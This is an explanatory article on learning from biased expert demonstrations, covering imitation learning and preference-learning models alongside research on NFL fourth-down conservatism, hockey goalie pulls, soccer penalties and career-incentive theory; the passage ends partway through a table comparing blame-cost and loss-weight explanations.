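# Learning from expert demonstrations when experts are systematically biased by career incentives

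## Copying experts, and the fourth-down decision as a test case

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of an expert doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, a formula for good driving is hard to write, a system that maximises a flawed formula can exploit the flaw, and learning by trial and error on a public road is dangerous. Learning from recordings of a competent driver avoids these problems. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes this case but cautions that if the expert's behaviour is suboptimal or inconsistent, the system may not perform as hoped.

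Experts sometimes fall short for reasons that have little to do with skill. One such reason is a career incentive, a reward or penalty to the expert's job or reputation that does not track how well the task is done. For example, a doctor might order a scan mainly because nobody could fault her for ordering it. The record includes her choice but not her motive. If her colleagues face the same threat of complaint, their choices will be biased in the same direction, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias. American football is an unusually clean setting for studying this problem because coaches face the same decision repeatedly, and the choice that wins most often does not seem to be the one that draws the least criticism.

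### Three ways of learning from an expert

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. The notation π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The demonstrator is the expert whose recorded choices serve as training data. A demonstration is a stretch of that record, written as a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each giving a situation and what the demonstrator did in it. The task objective is what the learner is supposed to achieve, such as arriving safely or winning the game, and it may not appear anywhere in the data.

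Behaviour cloning is the most direct method. It treats the demonstrator's action as the right answer and trains a policy to predict it, much as one would train a program to label photographs. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this quantity, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, as the objective for policies that output probabilities. Each term is close to zero when the policy assigns a high probability to the demonstrator's action, and large when it assigns a low one. The sum does not depend on whether the action worked out. The method therefore assumes that the expert acts optimally, so that the recorded action is the correct one, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly.

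Inverse reinforcement learning goes behind the actions and looks for an objective that would make them sensible. The objective takes the form of a reward function r(s, a), a score for taking action a in situation s. Let V(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect, and let π* be the demonstrator's policy. The basic requirement on r is then

V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every policy π,

and the learner trains a policy of its own to maximise whatever r it has found. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly, after an expert has driven some example routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction and has nothing to go on at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead pick up that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful on any street.

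Many rewards satisfy the inequality, including a reward of zero for everything, so every algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a popular choice. In its simplest form, it assumes that the demonstrator follows a whole course of action τ with probability proportional to exp(w·f(τ)), where f(τ) measures features of that course (such as stop signs passed) and w holds the weight of each feature. The algorithm then finds the weights that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

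Preference learning needs no demonstrations at all. A person looks at two options and picks the better one, and the learner infers a score for each option from many such judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Fitting the scores means minimising the sum of −log P over the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to all of them leaves every P unchanged. Developers of language models train a reward model this way on people's comparisons of alternative answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

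### Random error and shared bias

Nobody in the field thinks that experts are perfect. Reward learning began with demonstrators who behave optimally, but as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts, researchers soon moved to demonstrators who are rational with some noise. The usual version is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that for simple choices comes down to

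P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions on offer. The number β measures how rational the chooser is. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β grows towards infinity the chooser always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. Take two options whose rewards differ by one unit. The better one gets 50% of the choices at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

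Preference learning inherits the same assumption about human error, because the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options, as noted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Jeon and colleagues treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices, the first between two displayed options and the second among all the courses of action the person could have taken. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) lists the optimal demonstrator and the Boltzmann demonstrator as the two that inverse reinforcement learning algorithms commonly assume.

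The Boltzmann model allows for expert mistakes, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. It does not account for a pattern in those mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. When a systematic bias shapes people's judgements, the learned reward includes that bias.

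*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C, of which B is the shortest. The person takes A four days in a row. With the reward function held fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts B with high confidence for day five, because it treats each day's mistake as independent of the others.

In a large crowd, private habits like that walker's might well cancel, with some people attached to A and others to C. A shared bias is a departure from the task objective that most experts make in the same direction, so averaging over more experts does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option is truly 2.3 points better than another, and expert i judges the gap to be 2.3 + b + eᵢ, where b is the same for everyone and eᵢ is a personal error that averages zero but is typically about 5 points in size.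 If b is zero, a single expert will often prefer the wrong option, but the average of a hundred independent experts is off by only about half a point. If b is −3, the average settles near −0.7, which favors the wrong option, and adding more experts only makes that wrong answer look more certain.

In practice, this distinction is less sharp. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* also reports that a noisy-rational model can approximate many known systematic biases if β is learned instead of assumed, and that this improves the inferred rewards. But β only sets how much weight the demonstrator's choices carry. Learning it should help with a biased expert who still picks the better option more often than not, but it doesn't show which way to correct an expert who doesn't.

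### The fourth-down decision

To detect a bias that experts share, one needs to know the task objective independently of what the experts did. This is rarely possible, but sport comes close. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) tests whether firms make the choices that serve them best. It uses professional football partly because a coach's tactical choices affect a team's profits almost entirely through its chances of winning. The fourth-down decision also comes up constantly, and every coach can look up what the others did.

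Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, use a public record of National Football League (NFL) games. The main portion of the record covers 2006 to 2021 and contains 600,825 plays from 4,101 games. Each entry lists the field position, score, time remaining and other circumstances alongside what the team did, so the record already consists of situation–action pairs. It is a little less detailed than what a coach sees because distances are rounded to the yard. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* that two inches to go and 71 inches to go both appear as one yard, although coaches behave differently in the two cases and succeed at different rates.

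In American football, two teams defend opposite ends of a 100-yard field. The team with the ball gets four plays, called downs, to advance it ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. Carrying the ball over the opponent's goal line scores a touchdown, worth six points plus a nearly automatic extra point. "Fourth and 1" means fourth down with one yard still to gain. Yard-line numbers rise from each goal line to 50 in the middle, so a team on its opponent's 35 is 35 yards from a touchdown.

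On fourth down, the team has one play left and its coach has three options. The team can punt, which means kicking the ball to the opponent, usually so that the opponent starts further from scoring. It can attempt a field goal, a kick between two posts that earns three points. If the kick misses, the opponent normally takes over from where the kicker stood. Or the team can go for it, running an ordinary play to gain the missing yards. If it gains them, it keeps the ball and gets four new downs; otherwise, the opponent takes over at that point on the field.

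Analysts compare these options on two scales. Expected points is the average value of the next score in the game, counted as positive if the team with the ball gets it and negative if the opponent does. Win probability is the estimated chance that the team wins from its current situation. The two scales can rank the same options differently. In Romer's example, a team trails by two points with time running out. Three certain points and a three-sevenths chance of seven points have the same average value, but the first wins the game and the second probably loses it. Brill and colleagues conclude that expected points is the wrong objective because teams play to win.

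Nobody can observe a win probability directly. Analysts fit statistical models to past games, using the score, the clock, the field position and so on, and then combine the results. For going for it, the calculation is

WP(go) = P(success) × WP(after success) + P(failure) × WP(after failure).

After a failed attempt, the opponent has the ball, so the last term is one minus the opponent's win probability from that spot. A punt works the same way, using the spot where the opponent is likely to take over.

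The running example is one of Romer's cases. Early in a game between evenly matched teams, the offence has fourth and 1 between its opponent's 35 and 40. This is an awkward place to kick from. A field goal would have to travel 53 to 58 yards, because the posts stand ten yards behind the goal line and the kicker stands about eight yards behind the play. A punt would also gain little ground. Around the opponent's 33, a kick is worth only as much as pushing the opponent back 25 yards, compared with about 38 yards for kicks from the team's own half.

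If the team punts, its chance of winning is about 51%. If it goes for it, it succeeds 64% of the time and then has about a 57% chance of winning; if it fails, its chance drops to about 47%. The weighted average is about 53.3%, so going for it adds a little over two percentage points of win probability, which is a lot for a single play in the first quarter. Romer puts the break-even success rate at 39%, so going for it would still be the better choice even if the true rate were well below 64%. Yet teams in this position kicked about half the time.

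The figures describe the 1998 to 2000 seasons, and Sandholtz and colleagues find that coaches have since grown more tolerant of risk on fourth down. The 64% comes from third-and-1 plays, because teams went for it on fourth down too rarely to give a reliable rate. Coaches also know things that averages leave out, such as an injured kicker or a tired defence. Romer considered whether such knowledge could justify the kicks and found no sign of it on the scale required. His paper gives evidence about how coaches chose but contains no learning algorithm, so any claim about what a machine would learn from those choices is an inference that needs separate evidence.

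With win probability as the reward, going for it leads by 2.3 percentage points, so the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2.3β)), which is above one half for every positive β. Teams that kick half the time fit only a β near zero, which describes a coach who chooses almost at random. Elsewhere on the field, Romer found situations where going for it was better on average but teams kicked nearly every time, and no β of zero or more can reproduce that. To fit those choices, a learner has to drop either the assumption that coaches are trying only to win or the assumption that their mistakes are random.

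## How far coaches depart from winning play

Analysts have argued since at least 1978 that NFL teams kick too often on fourth down. Romer's study is still the natural starting point because he estimated the value of each option across the whole field and then counted how often coaches chose each one.

### Putting a price on field position

Comparing a punt with a failed attempt means knowing how much it is worth to have the ball at one spot rather than another. Romer defined 101 situations: a first down on each of the field's 99 yard lines, plus two kinds of kickoff (the kick that restarts play after a score). The value V of a situation is the number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore its opponent from then on, on average, if the teams are equally good. Each value depends on the ones that follow it:

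V(now) = average of [P + B × V(next)]

Here P is the net number of points the team scores before the next situation arises. B is +1 if the same team has the ball then and −1 if the opponent does, because a position's value to one team is the negative of its value to the other. Suppose a team fails to gain a first down and punts, and the opponent starts on its own 27-yard line, a position worth about 0.6 points. Then P is 0, B is −1, and the first team's position turned out to be worth about −0.6.

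Each value in the equation depends on other values, so solving it takes repeated calculation. The calculation starts with all the values at zero, averages the right-hand side over every recorded instance of each situation, puts the results back in, and repeats until the values stop changing. This is a form of dynamic programming, which works out what a position is worth from the positions it leads to. Romer ran a regression that gives the same answer, and he smoothed the results so that neighbouring yard lines have similar values.

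Romer used the first quarters of 732 regular-season games between 1998 and 2000, which gave him 11,112 situations. He chose first quarters because neither side is usually far ahead that early and half-time is still far off. He estimated the value of a first down on a team's own 1-yard line at −1.6 points, which means that a team starting there can expect to be outscored by 1.6 points from then on. The value reaches zero around the 15 and then rises by about a point every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points. Since a team that scores has to kick off, a field goal has a net value of about 2.4 points and a touchdown about 6.4.

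Romer used these values to compare kicking with going for it on fourth down. He estimated the results of kicking from 2,560 actual kicks and the results of going for it from third-down plays. In its own half, a team does better on average by going for it whenever it needs less than about four yards. That limit rises to nearly ten yards around the opponent's 33-yard line, where kicks are least valuable, and falls back to four at the 21. At or inside the opponent's 5-yard line, going for it is always better on average.

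The easiest case to check by hand is fourth down on the opponent's 2-yard line, early in the game. A field goal attempt almost always scores three points, and a touchdown attempt scores seven about three times in seven, so each yields about three points on average. Trying for the touchdown is better because a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, whereas after any score the opponent receives a kickoff, which is as good as a first down on its own 27. Romer calculates that trying for the touchdown raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points, and that it would be worthwhile with only an 18% chance of success. Teams in his sample faced this decision nine times and kicked every time.

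Overall, teams went for it on 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better on average, and kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where going for it was better. Kicks therefore made up all but nine of the 968 choices that went against the estimates, a clear sign of a shared bias.

Such a pattern could have several innocent explanations, and Romer tested the main ones. The most obvious is that he counted points, while coaches care about winning. To check this, he estimated how early points affect a team's chance of winning. Final scores are a poor guide because teams change their tactics late in close games, so he built artificial results by adding together first-half scores from pairs of games with similar betting odds. In these results, an extra field goal in the first quarter raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and an extra touchdown raised it by 16.2. The touchdown was therefore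 2.4 times as valuable, slightly more than the 7-to-3 ratio in points, which suggests that maximising points early in a game is close to maximising wins.

Caution also doesn't explain what teams did when they were behind. A trailing team should welcome risk, because playing safe leaves it behind. Romer examined 3,065 fourth downs from the last three quarters in which the team with the ball was behind but still had a realistic chance of winning. His first-quarter values, which give no extra credit for risk, favoured going for it 1,147 times, but teams went for it only 596 times.

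Another possibility is that a failed attempt demoralises the team. Romer looked at what followed 636 very bad plays and 628 touchdowns and found no sign that either affected how teams then played. Teams went for it on only seven of the 512 fourth downs in their own half where the averages favoured doing so. For coaches' private knowledge about their players to explain this, it would have to have given them good reason to expect worse than average results on almost all the others.

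Romer calls the effect of these kicks on a team's season modest. The average team made 0.66 of them per first quarter and lost 0.35 points on each, or 0.23 points a game. A point is worth about 2.3 percentage points of win probability, so the first-quarter kicks lowered a team's chance of winning by roughly half a percentage point. Assuming the other quarters are similar, Romer multiplied by four and got 2.1 percentage points a game, so avoiding these kicks would give a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. The individual mistakes are large, but each team makes fewer than three a game.

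### Disputes about the size of the gap

Romer's comparison of averages can mislead if the teams that kick differ from the teams that don't. To address this, Yam and Lopez (2019) matched teams that kicked with teams that had gone for it, using 17 recorded variables such as yard line, score, time remaining and timeouts. They used the second group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened if the first group had gone for it, and measured the difference in win probability instead of points. Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023), in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*, report the estimated loss from kicking too often as about 0.4 wins per season, and describe the view that NFL teams have been too conservative as close to universal in the literature.

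The best challenge to the 0.4 figure came from Lopez, who helped produce it. Matching can only balance recorded variables, and the league's public record gives the distance to go in whole yards. *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (Lopez, 2019) used data from chips in the players' shoulder pads and the ball to recover the exact distances for 2017 to 2019. On fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked typically needed 0.98 yards.

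About a quarter of a yard matters at this range. With inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on roughly 79% of their attempts. At the long end of fourth and 1, they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on around 55%. Analysts were therefore judging the teams that kicked by the results of teams that had easier attempts.

Lopez reran the earlier analysis on the new seasons to measure the effect of rounding. With whole-yard distances, a more aggressive strategy was worth 0.35 wins per team per year, and each kick lowered win probability by an average of 3.8 percentage points. With exact distances, the figures fell to 0.22 wins and 2.2 percentage points, so about 40% of the apparent benefit had come from rounding.

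Matching teams on the public record may even have made the problem worse by widening the difference in their exact distance from the first-down mark, which the record leaves out. If two teams look identical in the record and both seem unlikely to go for it, one that goes for it anyway probably has a reason. Lopez found that such teams were more than half a yard closer to the mark than the apparently similar teams that kicked.

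This correction is serious, but it doesn't change the direction of the finding. The 95% interval for the estimated loss from each kick is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, which excludes zero. Lopez also accepts that accounting for other missing variables could raise the estimate again. Romer's figures should be less affected by rounding, since teams run a play on third down whatever the exact distance. Even fourth-and-1 attempts from the long end of that range succeeded more often than the 39% needed to break even in the running example, although the teams that tried them may have had particular reasons for confidence.

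Brill and colleagues also question whether analysts know the right answer as often as they think. A database of 600,000 plays contains only about 4,000 independent wins and losses to learn from, because every play in a game shares the same final result. To see how much this matters, they refitted their model to 101 resampled versions of the league's history and checked how often the recommendation stayed the same.

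Brill and colleagues give the example of a 2023 game between New England and Indianapolis. New England was down four points in the third quarter and faced fourth down with three yards to go at the Indianapolis 17-yard line. A popular public model strongly favored going for it, estimating a win probability 3.6 percentage points higher than for a field goal attempt. Brill and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points, with a plausible range from −4 to 5, and 44% of their refitted models favored the field goal, so their analysis doesn't establish that kicking would have been a mistake.

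The best choice was clear on only 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, meaning that at least 83% of the refitted models gave the same result. On 44% of fourth downs, the best option's estimated advantage was under one percentage point. Many of the decisions that television analysts call coaching errors are therefore too close to judge.

Brill and colleagues excluded the doubtful cases and still found the earlier bias toward kicking. Coaches kicked 91% of the time when the researchers were confident that kicking was right, but went for it only 49% of the time when the researchers were confident that going for it was right. If the coaches' mistakes were random, the two rates would probably be much closer. Romer's counts imply rates of 99% and 10%, but these aren't directly comparable with the newer figures because Romer included close decisions and looked only at first quarters, and coaches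 have since become bolder.

The 49% figure also relies on whole-yard distances, as Brill and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the apparent errors will be long fourth-and-1s, where the coach could see the exact distance but the data did not record it. They also don't know which play the coach had in mind, and some teams have a short-yardage play that works far more often than the league average. Better data would probably narrow the gap between 91% and 49%, but closing it would take a much larger correction than Lopez's.

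Coaches' departures from winning play lose their teams an estimated 0.2 to 0.4 wins a season, approximately, depending on the years and the method. Every estimate is a loss, and for anyone planning to train a system on these records, that consistency matters more than the size of the loss.

### Passing in football

Romer says that the fourth-down kick may be an isolated departure from winning play, and that his data can't show whether it is. Other decisions in sport offer some evidence, but its quality is mixed.

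The closest comparison is the choice between passing (throwing the ball forward) and running with it. Analysts have long held that NFL teams should pass more. *Simulation-Based Decision Making in the NFL using NFLSimulatoR* (2021) cites a 2018 analysis by Hermsmeyer, which concluded that teams still passed too little after the league had moved towards passing. Baumer and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Alamar of games from 2005 to 2008, which reached a similar conclusion for some situations.

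Lopez disputes the inference. Passes do gain more on average, but coaches don't choose between passing and running at random. They call a pass when they trust the quarterback and like the look of the defence, and the public record omits much of what they see, including whether the quarterback is fit. To show that teams run too often, one would have to show that the teams that ran would have done better by passing, which is a much stronger claim. Fourth-down research faced the same objection, and correcting for exact distance reduced the estimated bias but did not eliminate it. Passing has no equivalent correction, because the missing information isn't a single variable. Defences would also adjust to a team that passed more, so today's averages are a poor guide to how well the extra passes would work. The case for a bias against passing is plausible but a good deal weaker than the case about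 kicking.

### Pulling the goalkeeper in hockey

Ice hockey is a better parallel. A team losing near the end of a game can "pull" its goalkeeper, replacing him with a sixth attacker and leaving its net empty. In *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, Beaudoin and Swartz measured the effect using every game of the 2007–08 National Hockey League season. A team scores about once every 26 to 29 minutes when both goalkeepers are on the ice and each side has five skaters. After pulling its goalkeeper, it scores every 8.5 minutes but concedes roughly every three.

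That would be a terrible trade in the middle of a level game. It makes sense for a team one goal down with little time left, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, while an equaliser gives the team a chance to win. Coaches that season usually waited to make the trade until about one minute remained if they were a goal down, or a minute and a half if they were two down.

Beaudoin and Swartz simulated 150 million games for each strategy for pulling the goalkeeper. They measured success in league points, where a win earns two and an overtime loss earns one. An away team trailing by a goal with three minutes left could expect 0.20 points under the usual practice, and 0.25 if it pulled the goalkeeper at once and kept him off until the score was level. For a home team two goals down with six minutes left, the best strategy they tried raised expected points from 0.051 to 0.080.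 Over an 82-game season, pulling the goalkeeper whenever the team trailed with under three minutes left was worth about one extra point, and a bolder plan was worth 1.5. As with fourth downs, the gain is large in these situations but small over a season.

Other researchers disagree about how early a losing team should pull its goalie. A 2018 model by Asness and Brown divides the game into ten-second steps and works backwards from the end, as Romer's method does with field position. It puts the best moment at 6 minutes 10 seconds from the end for a team one goal down. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* adds the puck's location, which the earlier model ignores, and assumes that the coach has to live with his choice for about a minute. If play is about to restart near the opponent's goal, the coach should then pull the goalie with just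 over nine minutes left. If it is about to restart near his own, he should wait until the last ten seconds. So a coach who waits isn't always wrong, and a single recommended time is too crude.

Beaudoin and Swartz report that all the earlier papers they reviewed favoured pulling the goalkeeper sooner than coaches did, and later models support the same conclusion. However, all of these models assume that scoring rates with an empty net would be the same with five or six minutes left, while most of the data comes from the last minute or two because coaches seldom pulled the goalkeeper earlier. According to the sports broadcaster TSN (2018), coaches traditionally pulled the goalkeeper about 70 seconds from the end, with a clear shift towards earlier pulls from the 2014–15 season, so better data should be accumulating.

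### Goalkeepers facing penalties

In all the cases so far, the conventional option is also the cautious one. Coaches normally kick on fourth down, and kicking also has less variable results, so football alone can't show whether coaches are drawn to convention or to safety. Penalty kicks in soccer could separate the two, because there the convention is to act.

A penalty takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose at about the moment of the kick whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) covers 286 penalties from top leagues and championships around the world, classified by three judges. The sample excludes shots that missed the goal and a few on which the judges disagreed.

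| Goalkeeper's choice | Times chosen | Kicks saved | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Dive right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers stayed put only 6% of the time, even though staying was more than twice as successful as diving. Bar-Eli and colleagues also surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 of them considered diving more normal than standing still. About half said they would feel the same about conceding a goal whether they had stayed or dived. Of the 15 who would feel differently, 11 would feel worse after staying. On this account, goalkeepers tend to choose the option that looks like trying over the one that prevents more goals.

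Other researchers have disputed this famous result. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that it is a mistake to treat the goalkeeper as the only one making a choice. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would stop shooting down the middle, and the advantage of standing still would vanish. The right standard is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both players vary their choices unpredictably and neither could do better by changing their mix. By that standard, goalkeepers were close to optimal in both the original data and 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga.

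Bar-Eli and colleagues had already conceded part of this, since they claimed only that staying was best given how kickers were shooting at the time. They could also reply that in equilibrium every option a goalkeeper uses should save about the same share of kicks, because otherwise he would switch to the better one, and that staying saved 33% while diving saved only 13%. But the 33% comes from 18 kicks, and three fewer saves would have brought it down to 17%.

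Later data make the original result look fragile. *Wie wahrscheinlich ist ein Treffer beim Elfmeter?* (2014), a study from Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, analysed 402 penalties, mostly from the Bundesliga between 2010 and 2014. It calculated that goalkeepers should stay in the centre 10% of the time, and they stayed about 7% of the time. The two samples differ most in how often kickers shot down the middle, which was 29% of the time in Bar-Eli and colleagues' data and 13% in Frankfurt's. Diving was the better choice against the Frankfurt kickers. Always staying in the centre would have stopped about 13% of penalties, since goalkeepers who stayed saved every central kick. Always diving towards the kicker's stronger side would have stopped about 20%, since half the kicks went there and around 40% of those failed when the goalkeeper guessed right.

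The best choice also depends on the goalkeeper's physical abilities, according to *Stop Guessing* (2025), which sets out a method for optimising goalkeepers' choices. An average pooled across goalkeepers could therefore misjudge one who is unusually quick or slow.

The goalkeepers therefore show how a bias towards convention could push experts into action, but they are weak evidence that it does. The fourth-down and hockey findings are better supported, but in those cases the conventional choice is also the cautious one. In the Frankfurt data, the kickers departed most clearly from equilibrium. They aimed at their stronger side 50% of the time when 42% would have been best, and down the middle 13% of the time instead of 17%. Christian Rieck, who led the group, suggests that they find the courage to shoot at the centre a little more often.

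## Why coaches choose this way: career incentives and rival explanations

A learner needs to know why coaches kick. If a coach kicks because he knows his best blocker is hurt, his choice reflects information the learner should use. But if he kicks to avoid criticism, he is protecting his job, and that doesn't help a learner trying to win games. Career incentives are the best-known explanation for kicking. Economists developed the theory to explain the behavior of company managers, and it applies fairly well to coaches.

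### How reputation makes managers cautious

Employers rarely know how able a manager is, so they judge from results and set future pay accordingly. The economist Eugene Fama argued that this would keep managers honest without special contracts. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, showed that Fama was right only under narrow conditions, and that when a decision involves risk, concern for reputation itself creates the conflict between manager and firm.

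In Holmström's first example, a manager decides whether to propose a project. He is talented with probability η (eta), and nobody, including him, knows whether he is. The project succeeds with probability l_T if he is talented and with a lower probability if he isn't, which gives an overall chance of success p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the employer's new belief that he is talented:

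after a success: η × l_T / p

after a failure: η × (1 − l_T) / (1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager is as likely to be talented as not, and that talented managers succeed 80% of the time and others 40%. The overall success rate is then 60%. A success raises the employer's belief that the manager is talented to 67% and a failure lowers it to 25%, and the weighted average of the two is 50%, where it started. So the project makes the manager's reputation less certain without improving it on average. If his pay follows his reputation and he dislikes risking it, he will propose nothing, however much the firm stands to gain, because the firm's profit doesn't affect either updated belief. Holmström adds that such a manager prefers projects where outside causes could account for a failure. A punt is somewhat like this, since dozens of plays by other people come between the kick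 and the final score.

The second example applies even to a manager who doesn't mind risk. In it, only the manager knows s, the chance that a talented manager would succeed with the opportunity. An untalented one would succeed half the time. The firm gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it wants him to go ahead whenever s is above 50%. The firm knows only that s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%.

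Suppose the firm trusts him to follow that rule and again gives him even odds of being talented. The average s among the projects he accepts is then 75%, so a success raises the firm's belief to 60% and a failure lowers it to 33%. A manager whose s is barely above 50% can expect to end up at about 47%, whereas he would have stayed at 50% by doing nothing, because the firm would judge him as if he'd had a typical opportunity when he had a marginal one. With these numbers, Holmström's condition implies that he should go ahead only if s is above 75%. But once the firm works that out, a failure looks even worse, so the threshold rises again and keeps rising until the manager never invests.

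Coaches do sometimes go for it, so the extreme result doesn't describe football accurately. Holmström lists forces that would soften it. For example, a manager who knows that his employer underrates him may take risks to prove his ability. Still, the examples show that a manager worried about his reputation leans towards the option that reveals least about him.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, considered more than one manager. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private signal about whether the investment will pay. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise, and neither manager knows which type he is. The labour market then looks at both decisions and the result. Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to get the same signal, because they are picking up on the same facts.

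An example shows why this matters. Suppose that half of managers are smart, that all smart managers see the same signal, that this signal is right 70% of the time, and that dumb managers are guessing. If both managers act on their signals, the market's belief that the second one is smart moves from 50% to one of these values:

| | First manager was right | First manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager was right | 64% | 47% |
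| Second manager was wrong | 20% | 53% |

Failing together does not harm the second manager's reputation, because two smart managers would have made the same mistake. Failing alone damages it badly, and even succeeding alone hurts it slightly, because the disagreement proves that at least one of the two is dumb. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. In this example, the second manager's reputation is 53% after failing conventionally and 47% after succeeding unconventionally. If his signal contradicts the first manager's decision, he therefore does better to ignore the signal and copy the decision.

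Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that managers can copy each other even if smart managers don't get the same signal. If the first decision already makes one answer look more likely, a manager who goes against that answer expects to look wrong, which is usually enough reason to copy. In a long line of managers, a herd is certain to form eventually, and from then on the decisions contain none of the managers' private information. This makes agreement among experts less informative. If all 32 NFL head coaches kick from the same spot, their decisions may provide much less information than 32 independent opinions would.

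Romer points out in a footnote that herding can magnify a departure from winning play but can't explain why the departure is towards kicking. Herding could equally well have produced a league in which everyone went for it and the lone punter looked foolish. The preference for kicking may have a historical cause. Ruscio and Guiliano (2021), in *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, suggest that kicking may have been sensible in earlier, lower-scoring eras, when field position and three points counted for more. Romer doubts this kind of explanation because analysts had already found coaches too cautious in the 1970s, so coaches would have to be adapting extremely slowly.

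Another possible reason coaches favor kicking is who gets blamed for a loss. Ruscio and Guiliano describe the usual reasoning. When a team kicks and loses, fans and reporters fault the players for performing badly, but when it goes for it and loses, they can call the coach reckless. Kicking shifts responsibility away from the coach, which is close to what Holmström's manager wants.

### Putting a number on blame

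A simple model captures the idea. Let Δ be the win probability a team gains by going for it instead of kicking, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and c the blame cost, meaning the personal cost to the coach of failing after an unconventional choice, measured in percentage points of win probability. The coach goes for it only if

Δ > (1 − p) × c.

In the running example (fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40), Romer's rounded figures give a Δ of about 2.4 points. The attempt fails 36% of the time, and 2.4 / 0.36 is about 6.7. A coach who weighs the blame for a failed attempt at more than 6.7 points will punt, even if he knows that punting makes his team less likely to win.

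The 6.7 points are large compared with a gain of 2.4, but they amount to only a fifteenth of a game. The coach will punt if one conspicuous failure harms his career a fifteenth as much as an extra defeat would, which doesn't seem far-fetched for a decision that people may argue about all week.

A coach who doesn't fear blame needs a success rate of about 40% before he will go for it in this situation. If being blamed for a failure is as bad to him as losing 3 points, he needs 54%. If it is as bad as losing 6.7 points, he needs 64%, which is the actual success rate. If coaches' aversion to blame varied around 6.7 points, some would go for it and others would punt, as they did.

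The model is crude because it ignores any credit a coach earns when the attempt works, which would make him bolder, and any blame for a kick that goes wrong. Strictly, c is how much more blame he gets for a failed attempt than for a failed kick.

Romer instead calculated how much more heavily a coach would have to weigh falls in win probability than rises to be indifferent between the attempt and the punt. Compared with punting, a successful attempt raises win probability by 6 percentage points and happens 64% of the time. A failed attempt lowers it by 4 points and happens 36% of the time. Weighted by how often they happen, the gain is 3.84 points and the loss is 1.44, a ratio of 2.7, which Romer gives as roughly three.

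These two explanations describe the same choice. Counting a 4-point fall 2.7 times instead of once adds about 6.7 points to the penalty for failing, the same amount as the blame penalty from before. No amount of data on this one situation could therefore distinguish a coach who fears criticism from one who hates watching his chances drop.

Data on several situations might distinguish a blame penalty from a weight on losses. The blame penalty is the same however far the win probability falls, whereas a weight on losses matters more when the fall is larger. Romer's two goal-line examples allow a rough comparison. The loss weight in each can be calculated from his break-even success rate, which is 18% from the 2-yard line and 16% from the 1.

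| Fourth down | Gain from going for it | Chance of failure | Blame cost needed to justify kicking | Loss weight needed to justify kicking | How often teams kicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yard to go, opponent's 35 to 40 | 2.4 points | 36% | 6.7 points | 2.7 | About half the time |
| Opponent's 2-yard line | 3 points | 57% | 5.3 points | 3.4 | 9 times out of 9 |
| Opponent's 1-yard line | 5 points | 38% | 13 points | 8.6 | About half the time |

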